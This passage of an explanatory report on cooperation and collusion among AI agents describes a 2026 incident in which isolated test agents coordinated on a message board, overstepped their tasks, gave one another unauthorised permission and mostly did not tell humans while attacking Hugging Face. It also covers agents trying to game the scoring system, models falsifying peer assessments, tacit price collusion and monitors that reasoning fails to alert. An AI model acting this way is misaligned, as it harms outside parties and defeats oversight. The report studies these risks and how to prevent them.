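Ming Li and colleagues blame the lack of a shared social memory. Human communities have stories, records and well-known members that newcomers learn about, whereas Moltbook's agents could hardly name a notable user. Posts were publicly archived, but an agent that runs for a few minutes and reads the latest posts may never see most of the archive. Ning Li found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents came from new posts with few votes, so the order of the feed largely determined which agents met.

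Shared memory can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the naming game formed a convention even though each remembered only its own last five rounds. They did have a shared stake, since both partners lost points when they failed to match. On Moltbook, an agent lost nothing by ignoring everyone else. The token-trading messages show how quickly activity can grow when there is something to gain. They made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February, though people hoping to make money may have directed much of this.

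High stakes aren't enough either when agents' interests conflict. The agents in the experiment by Willis and colleagues had a lot to lose, but they couldn't tell who had cooperated, and selfishness spread in the larger groups. Agents need to recognise one another over time to reward cooperators or follow a leader. Moltbook's accounts had names, but one owner could control hundreds of them and change an agent's instructions, so a name didn't reliably predict future behaviour. In Ellawela's Avalon games, by contrast, five agents with fixed names and notes on one another spoke of reputations within a few dozen games.

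A simple convention therefore seems to need only a shared stake and some private memory, while reputations and leaders also need persistent identities and a way to pass on what others have done. Nobody has tested this directly by adding these features one at a time to a large population of agents. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents invented conventions on their message board. They had related tasks and a common record to write in, both of which Moltbook's agents largely lacked.

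## What did agents do when they found one another in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a place where they could leave messages for one another. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to work together, but unlike most agents on Moltbook, they answered one another's questions and built on one another's work.

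OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the board attracted mainly agents that were stuck.

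The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. This was far more than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

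GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for analysing the incident, because about 5 per cent of the agents involved also ran on it. The rest ran on an unreleased research model. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were describing. The investigators warn that this may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them deliberately. The evidence about which agent wrote which message is stronger than the evidence about motives, because the investigation traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, and could withhold confidential details.

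### A request for help

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. New arrivals were often excited, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 apparently thought the others had discovered messaging independently and did not fully realise that it had inspired them.

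Agents had done something similar in May, during training. One left a note asking others for a missing file, and other agents later found such notes and added their own. Another board had appeared about five hours before the main one, but fewer agents used it.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the main board's messages by their wording, which gave these approximate totals for 7 to 13 July:

| Type of message | Number | Share |
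|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The agents also shared more than 5,000 files. At least 24,778 messages on the board were replies that named a sender or recipient.

### Names, mailboxes and a successor

Agents chose their own handles, often based on the name or number of their task. A handle usually referred to the same agent throughout, and agents with the same task could find one another and form small teams. The investigators don't describe any system of ratings, but agents sometimes gossiped about others by name. In a message that OpenAI quotes, one agent complained that another, called OURC817C, was blocking shared work and had ignored requests to pause.

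The board soon held so many entries that messages were hard to find. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a separate folder where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E created its own, apparently without knowing about the first. It told other agents how to use its mailbox, which held 12 entries by 11 July. A third agent also opened a mailbox, and seven minutes later another agent inspected it and copied the idea. That copy eventually received 124 entries.

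Like a word in the naming game, a mailbox is useful only if others use it too. The two separate inventions suggest that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which may have helped the agents settle on conventions quickly. The last case is better evidence of social learning, since the agent saw another's mailbox and decided to do the same.

About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work longer. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes and promised credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that agents like this "can take over research" and sent a file of its main findings. Projects could therefore continue after the agents that started them had stopped running.

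PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of the work on. By the investigators' rough estimate, it sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it, though with so small a sample the true share could be between about 15 and 50 per cent. PHASEONE[big] had no evident means of forcing other agents to obey. Other agents started and led the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents often specialised in particular parts of the work.

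### HOLD, VETO and GO

Hundreds of agents working on shared files could easily undo one another's work. They developed short commands to prevent this. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait or leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and GO to tell another agent to proceed. A shared resource could also have an owner, the only agent supposed to change it.

In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, B, was not responding. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. After looking at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, D announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and agreed to leave the file alone.

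The same rules failed when agents ignored them or followed them only in form. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed shared work despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. A third noticed that many agents were violating a HOLD but decided to keep obeying it. There was no penalty for breaking a rule, so compliance depended on each agent's willingness to cooperate.

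Agents also gave one another permission that they had no authority to give. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task did not allow this. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

On another occasion, an agent's deference to the board stopped it from acting. It had proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. The objector was not generally cautious. Apart from the capital letter, its handle, 38148C, matches that of the agent that had opened the way for the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, what the hesitant agent did depended on which peer happened to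 answer.

### How impersonation led to signed messages

Anyone could post under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent reported that it had confused two handles, posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. Another agent worried that someone might do this deliberately.

Within about half an hour, a coordinator called CDA announced that future GO messages would need a digital signature. It posted a public key so that others could check its later messages. Other agents copied the method, and by the end of the day 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. Four agents sent more than half of those messages. One agent planned to reserve its signature for high-stakes messages.

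Signatures solved the immediate problem of impersonation by linking each message to whoever had first claimed a name, but they could not establish that the first claim was honest or that the sender deserved to be obeyed. Agents also did not always verify them. One agent considered checking a signature but apparently acted without doing so, then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

### Joining the attack

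On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 suggested on the board that Hugging Face might hold useful material, and some agents began looking for ways in, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their answers. Early on 11 July, one agent reached some of Hugging Face's data, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in. The investigators identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90 per cent of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

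This does not mean that 90 per cent of all agents would have joined. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, and only those that went looking for unintended help were likely to find the board. Agents that disapproved could also leave, and OpenAI quotes some that did, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". An agent that stayed for hours had already shown some willingness to go beyond its instructions.

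Many participants recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Each agent that joined may have made the attack look to the next agent more acceptable and more likely to succeed.

GPT-5.6 Sol tagged the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the tags in detail. The table shows the most relevant reasons.

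| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scoring system | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining access or resources for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning help | 21 |

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what others were doing, and none of them did. One decided that reporting was not its task, while others saw no easy way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. Protecting other AI systems is one possible motive for not reporting, as in the experiments on peer-preservation, but the reasons they gave suggest that most agents never treated people as someone to consult.

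Activity fell sharply at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same time for unknown reasons. They included all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### Giving up one's own task

Agents also helped in ways that seemed to hurt their own chances. Some experiments could reveal more about the test but might end the run of the agent that tried them or make its task impossible. In one early case, an agent called 53927 volunteered for such an experiment and promised to report back. It never did, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

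PHASEONE[big] later appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruit, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Its recruiter urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the results could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it did.

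In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls this "peer altruism" and compares the pressure to the way people persuade one another. It resembles the donation game, except that a donor that stops running after it helps cannot receive anything in return or benefit from a better reputation. A strategic agent would therefore be expected to refuse, much as it would be expected to defect in a known last round.

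However, agents often thought they had little to lose. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had learned how to get the correct string for any task without solving it. They believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found the string, and that an agent which had already seen its string was "poisoned" and could no longer pass. KAM1196A and another recruit, EARLY[big], both believed they were poisoned. EARLY[big] had a very large budget left, but wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the donation game, this means these agents thought c was close to zero.

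An agent called 49903 invented one type of risky experiment, which several agents tried near the end of their budgets. But when its own turn came, 49903 cancelled the experiment because it decided the information was not worth the risk to its task. Some agents therefore weighed the benefit to others against the risk to their own tasks, and not all of them chose to help the group.

The belief behind these sacrifices was also wrong. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its string, so agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Agents on the board were better at correcting beliefs they could test. For example, when some agents predicted the next reset of their workspaces, others quickly noticed that the predictions had failed. Nobody could easily test how OpenAI scored an answer, because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted one. Hundreds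 of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist, and sharing information helped the mistake spread.

### Shared interest, training or identity?

A common interest explains much of what the agents did. Most could not solve their tasks, and a general shortcut would have helped them all. Pooling their work therefore made sense even if each agent cared only about its own score. The high rate of participation in the attack and the reasons in the table fit this explanation.

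Self-interest should also have produced free-riding, with agents working only on their own tasks while they waited for others to find the shortcut. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although agents did prefer shared work that would also help them. OpenAI mentions agents that offered their expertise in exchange for help, but the investigators found few explicit trades. An agent that had already solved its own task legitimately had nothing left to gain from a shortcut, but according to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, Cotra has said that some such agents helped anyway.

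Another self-interested reason to help is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice, so an agent that helps might expect its copies to help as well. *Liquid intelligence* rejects this explanation, but it can't be tested on this incident because nearly all the agents ran on the same model. A test would have to compare how agents treated copies of themselves with how they treated other models.

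Training could explain the agents' generosity where self-interest doesn't. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which could use an official tool to divide up a task during that training. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating spread to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. In its review, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs, and that training reinforced the use of improvised channels.

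*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes a mechanism in which each agent's reward during training depended on the whole group's success. If five agents each have a 20 per cent chance of solving their own task, and each receives a reward equal to the total number solved, each agent's expected reward is 1. If one agent gives up its task to find information that raises the others' chances to 50 per cent, every agent's expected reward rises to 2, including its own. With individual rewards, the same choice would reduce that agent's expected reward from 0.2 to zero.

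OpenAI has confirmed the multi-agent training but not this method of sharing rewards. The post cites older OpenAI projects that rewarded teams, which makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that the company used it here. *Liquid intelligence* objects that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like an older small model in a test of cooperation. But Sol made up only about 5 per cent of the agents, so the result is weak evidence about the main model.

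A commenter on the post suggests that training might have taught agents a simpler lesson, which is to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, whoever wrote them. Agents that work for a coordinator may be rewarded for this. They should then make sacrifices when another agent tells them to, whereas agents trained on group rewards should do so when they expect the group to benefit. The incident contains examples of both, since KAM1196A gave way to a recruiter, while the first volunteers for 49903's experiment came forward on their own and mentioned the benefit to others.

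A third explanation is that agents came to identify with the group. Many called it a "swarm" or a "collective", and one of the agents willing to sacrifice its task wrote, "We should obey collective." *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests this identity may have spread through the board as agents read one another's messages. *Liquid intelligence* argues that models have only a weak boundary between themselves and others, so an agent may treat another's text as part of its own work.

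The agents' words are weak evidence of a shared identity. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* is sceptical of reading plots into such reasoning, and notes that developers train models to think out loud because it improves their answers. Words like "sacrifice" and "honor" are also common in human stories, where the models probably learned them. A message can still affect behaviour, whatever produced it. *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* points out that one agent's guess could change another's search and then reach a third in a summary, much as a person's notes shape their later thinking.

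The agents' behavior also fits poorly with a single collective identity. They ignored one another's requests, disagreed about ethics and sometimes put their own tasks first. The incident does not show in-group bias in the strict sense either, because there was no comparable group of outside agents they could have treated worse.

The most likely explanation is that training made the agents ready to collaborate, and their shared problem determined what they collaborated on. Talk of a collective may have strengthened this tendency, but little suggests that it was the source. The best test would be to give the same impossible tasks to versions of the model from before and after its multi-agent training. Outside researchers can't run this test now because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

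## Can agents be made to cooperate without colluding?

The habit of collaborating that OpenAI trained into its main model probably helped hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face together. The problem is general, because the skills that let agents keep agreements with one another also let them collude against everyone else.

Price cartels and reciprocity in the donation game are stable under the same kind of condition. In both cases, patience, a good memory and quick retaliation make an agent a reliable partner. The condition has no term for the customers who pay the cartel's higher prices.

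### Why build cooperative skill at all?

Dafoe and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that researchers should develop cooperative skills in AI even though they can be misused. Failures to cooperate cause problems in driving, trade and international relations, and AI systems will increasingly take part in all three. The paper divides cooperative skill into four parts, each of which has an obvious misuse.

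| Skill | Wanted use | Unwanted use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding others | Working out what a partner needs | Working out whom one can deceive |
| Communication | Sharing information | Agreeing on prices in secret |
| Commitment | Making promises believable | Making threats believable |
| Institutions | Rewarding agents that help | Punishing sellers that undercut a cartel |

Dafoe and colleagues accept that a group that cooperates well can harm people outside it. But agents that lack the skills to cooperate also do damage. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible result, even though the agents lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help.

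*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of agents fail, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026). The other two are miscoordination, where agents that want the same thing get in one another's way, and conflict. Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between agents, difficulty in making commitments, group behaviour that no single agent shows, and new openings for attackers.

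Making agents better at cooperating should reduce miscoordination and conflict but also make collusion easier, so it is likely to do more good in a team that schedules hospital patients than among rival sellers.

### Can diversity prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about AI safety, argues that people could safely use even superintelligent systems that they don't trust, because developers can prevent the systems from colluding. The argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* runs roughly as follows:

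1. If several systems answer the same question or check one another's work, they can deceive people only by supporting the same false answer.
2. This becomes harder as the systems differ more in capability, knowledge and situation, because each has less basis for predicting what the others will do.
3. Adversarial roles, such as auditor or competitor, give some systems a reason to expose others.
4. Adding more systems usually makes collusion harder still.
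5. Developers can easily create these conditions, and have practical reasons to do so, since specialists and auditors are useful anyway.

Collusion is therefore avoidable, on this view, even if nobody has first solved the problem of giving each system the right goals.

The argument is strong if the systems decide independently, and its main weakness is that they may not. Suppose ten systems review a harmful plan, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 30 per cent, however many copies there are. If they all make the same choice half the time and decide independently otherwise, it is 64 per cent.

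Today's systems are probably far from independent. A few developers supply most of the leading models, which learn from similar text, and companies often run many copies of one model. In the Hugging Face incident, where nearly all the agents shared one model, investigators found none that reported the others to a human. The incident did not test Drexler's design, since nobody had assigned any of those agents to audit the others. However, the peer-preservation experiments did assign models to assess other models, and some falsified the results, so an adversarial role helps only if the model carries it out.

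Preventing agents from communicating doesn't solve the problem either. Cao and Hu showed in theory how sellers that take advice from the same model can end up with high prices without communicating. Agents may also cooperate merely because they believe they are alike. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments that gave language models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it changed little when the researchers replaced meaningful scores with arbitrary ones. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models.

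The argument also depends on the number of agents. It gives little reassurance about two highly capable systems debating each other before a human judge, because they need to settle on only one shared strategy.

Drexler is right that collusion isn't inevitable, and the objections mostly concern how much real diversity developers will provide. Keppo and colleagues found that using models that differ only in size may not be enough to prevent collusion. Diversity can also hinder desirable cooperation, since mixing models made teams less stable in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. Drexler's approach therefore suits review panels, whose members should reach their own conclusions, better than teams that have to coordinate closely.

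### Changing the rules of the game

Tewolde and others have tried to change the agents' situation without changing their goals. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. Two were familiar ones, repeated play with the same partner and reputation among changing partners. The other two were mediators and contracts, which the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 can illustrate.

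A mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. Suppose its published rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2. If A delegates but B stays out and defects, the mediator defects for A and both get 0. B gains nothing by staying out, whatever A does.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents agree that whoever defects by refusing to help must pay the other an amount t. Defecting against a helper now earns 3 − t, compared with 2 for helping. Against a defector, helping earns t − 1, while defecting earns 0 because the two payments cancel out. Helping is better in both cases if t is more than 1.

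The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, each told to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

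| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, cooperation can be an equilibrium with any of the four mechanisms, so the gaps between mechanisms reflect how well the models used them. Universal defection usually remains an equilibrium too. The researchers suggest that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, because an agent only has to read the new payoffs under a contract or decide whether to delegate to a mediator.

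Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This may be due to the experiment's design, which showed agents raw records but gave them no shared norm for judging those records. In ALIGN, where agents read one another's judgments, cooperation was often close to complete.

The gains from selection are encouraging, but they come from a simplified simulation in which the models' shares of the population changed while the models themselves did not learn or look for loopholes. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude was sometimes too generous and averaged 0.56, though with a wide margin of error.

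CoopEval counts only the players' payoffs, which limits its use for judging safety. In its version of the traveller's dilemma, two players each choose a price from $2 to $5. If both choose $5, both get $5. If one chooses $4 and the other stays at $5, the first gets $6 and the second gets $2, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both reach $2. The benchmark treats $5 each as full cooperation, although the same result between two sellers would be a cartel.

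Contracts could strengthen a real cartel in this way. In the market with 100 customers and two sellers, each seller earns $100 at the cartel price and $199 by undercutting. If a seller that undercuts has to pay its rival $100, it keeps only $99, so undercutting is not worthwhile however impatient the seller is. Courts would not enforce such a contract, but software that holds the sellers' money might. A service that sets prices for both sellers would be a mediator for the cartel.

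Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, and Tewolde is now studying whether mechanisms such as contracts and mediators can support useful cooperation without also helping agents harm outsiders. In CoopEval, the average payoff fell from 0.59 with regular partners to 0.32 or less with changing ones, so a platform that reshuffled its agents to break up cartels could also lose much of their useful cooperation. Keeping contracts and mediators, but publishing their terms and letting the people who would be harmed object, would do less damage than removing them.

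*The Multi Agent Minefield* summarises a related experiment from the benchmark *GT-HarmBench* (2026). The researchers turned 2,009 risk scenarios, such as arms races and climate summits, into games with two choices per side, and had 15 models play both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Prompts that described contracts, mediators or side payments raised this by 14 to 18 percentage points, and mediators helped most.

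According to the summary, safety may depend more on institutions than on training models to be nice. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the institutions were only sentences in a prompt. One was a statement that the model had signed a legal agreement to choose the good outcome, which is close to giving it the answer. This instruction would not weaken the cooperation people want, but someone has to know in advance which outcome is good.

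### Instructions, monitoring and fines

Operators could also tell pricing agents not to collude. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested this with two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The agents sold products that cost $1 to make, and set prices for 300 rounds without communicating. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

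profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

When instructed only to maximise profit, each agent earned 27.36 per round. It would have earned 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under a shared monopoly, so the profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30)/(33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44.

| Condition | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0 |
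| Monopoly benchmark | $1.93 | 1 |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that its behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Fined by another copy of the model | $1.64 | 0.39 |

In the experiment by Riemer and colleagues, agents told to avoid collusion charged more and earned less. The paper presents this as collusion that persists despite instructions, but it looks more like confusion in a small model. The profit gain of 0.19 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4. When Keppo and colleagues instructed agents to avoid tacit collusion, prices fell below the competitive benchmark, almost to cost.

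Such an instruction can apply only to prices, so it need not weaken other kinds of cooperation. But its effect is unpredictable, and sellers that always charge close to cost may be unable to cover their other expenses.

Closer supervision gives mixed results too. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three ways for a regulator to intervene: recording the agents' actions, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing prices. The best method depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and requests to revise brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three methods.

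Anto and Vazquez trace the differences to how each model's notes treated the regulator's limit. DeepSeek's notes treated it as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini's stayed just under it, and Claude's read as if Claude had discovered the right price itself. Neither the private notes nor the public justifications reliably revealed an agent's approach. A form requiring agents to disclose their conduct was clearer but still unreliable. Regulators would therefore need to test an intervention on each model, and perhaps again after each update. A veto on prices does not restrict other cooperation, but a regulator outside a simulation rarely knows the competitive price.

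Penalties that grow with the harm may depend less on wording. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, even with the prompt that had produced the higher prices. Adding an active third seller lowered prices most, to below the benchmark for a three-seller market.

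The damages follow a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages do because they rise with the overcharge. In a simplified case where a seller must pay three times what it overcharged, overcharging stops being profitable once the chance of having to pay reaches one in three. The fines in the DeepSeek experiment by Riemer and colleagues may have failed because a small model chose them, whereas Garra used a formula.

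Damages and new sellers would both do little harm to cooperation within a team. Damages could punish a seller whose prices are high for a good reason, such as a shortage. Encouraging new sellers avoids that problem and requires no proof of collusion, but it isn't possible in every market.

### What antitrust law misses

Courts could not easily impose such damages on agents that never made an agreement. The law firm Linklaters notes in *Agentic ai* that parallel conduct without an agreement is not itself unlawful. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can legally watch each other's signs and match every price increase. Ordering them to stop would be hard, since no seller can set a sensible price while ignoring its rival's.

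Lawmakers could tolerate this gap because people find tacit collusion difficult. Rivals can choose among many high prices, and they often fail to settle on one without talking. When they do talk, they tend to leave emails or witnesses. Riemer and colleagues argue that AI agents remove this limit, because they can reach high prices without communicating and without instructions that show any intention to collude.

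The gap does not cover everything agents do. Sellers that agree on minimum prices by chat, as they did in the auction experiments, leave the kind of evidence prosecutors already use. California also recently made it easier to bring a claim without direct evidence of a conspiracy. But Riemer and colleagues point out that high prices can have innocent causes, so a court that looked only at prices might punish lawful sellers.

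They also doubt that an agent's written reasoning can supply the missing evidence. They collected moments after which profits rose or fell sharply, and used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two to build a "steering vector", a set of numbers that they added to that activity while the model wrote. Steering one way gave a profit gain of 0.01, and the other way gave 0.78. Yet a model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. Six other models could not detect the change either.

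An agent's reasoning can look innocent while prices are high, although the evidence for this comes from a model that researchers had artificially altered. Explicit instructions to collude did change what the agents wrote. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) inserted worries about price wars into agents' notes and found that prices rose, so written plans can affect behaviour. Reading an agent's reasoning can expose a scheme, but finding no scheme there is poor evidence of innocence.

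### Should regulators certify pricing agents?

Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators should certify models by their behaviour before companies let them make market decisions. They propose four principles:

- Examiners keep the tests off the public internet and change them often, so that developers can't train models to pass them.
- Examiners judge prices and profits, and ignore what the agent says about its intentions. An agent that charges high prices through incompetence fails too.
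- The agent faces copies of itself as well as agents known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and lapses if the operator adds instructions, retrains the model or alters its internal activity.

The proposal doesn't require proof of intent, and testing copies against one another addresses a danger that ordinary safety tests could miss. But examiners can't tell from prices alone why an agent charges them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react if a rival undercut them. Examiners should therefore force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others punish it, as Calvano and colleagues did with simpler programs. Otherwise an agent could pass in a market where collusion didn't develop and still be ready to enforce a cartel elsewhere.

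It is also unclear how far a certificate would apply outside the test. Riemer and colleagues could calculate the competitive price because they had designed the market, and they acknowledge that nobody can do this for a real one. A fixed prompt template gives limited protection when an agent also reads its own notes and months of price history. An agent might also recognise the test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during inspections. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of this inside the model, but that method is still experimental.

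Steering towards competition gave the best result in the study, with an average price of $1.49. It also worked with different price levels and another family of models. However, a company that controls its own copy of a model could reverse the steering, and the reversed version produced the study's strongest collusion. A certificate would therefore need regular checks that the company still runs the approved version.

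Certification is therefore more promising as a minimum requirement for pricing agents than as proof that they will compete. It would not directly restrict cooperation in other work, but training a model to pass could make it worse at cooperating there. Riemer and colleagues tested their steered agents only on pricing. Testing the same agents on CoopEval and on a task with a shared goal would show whether they compete only where competition is wanted.
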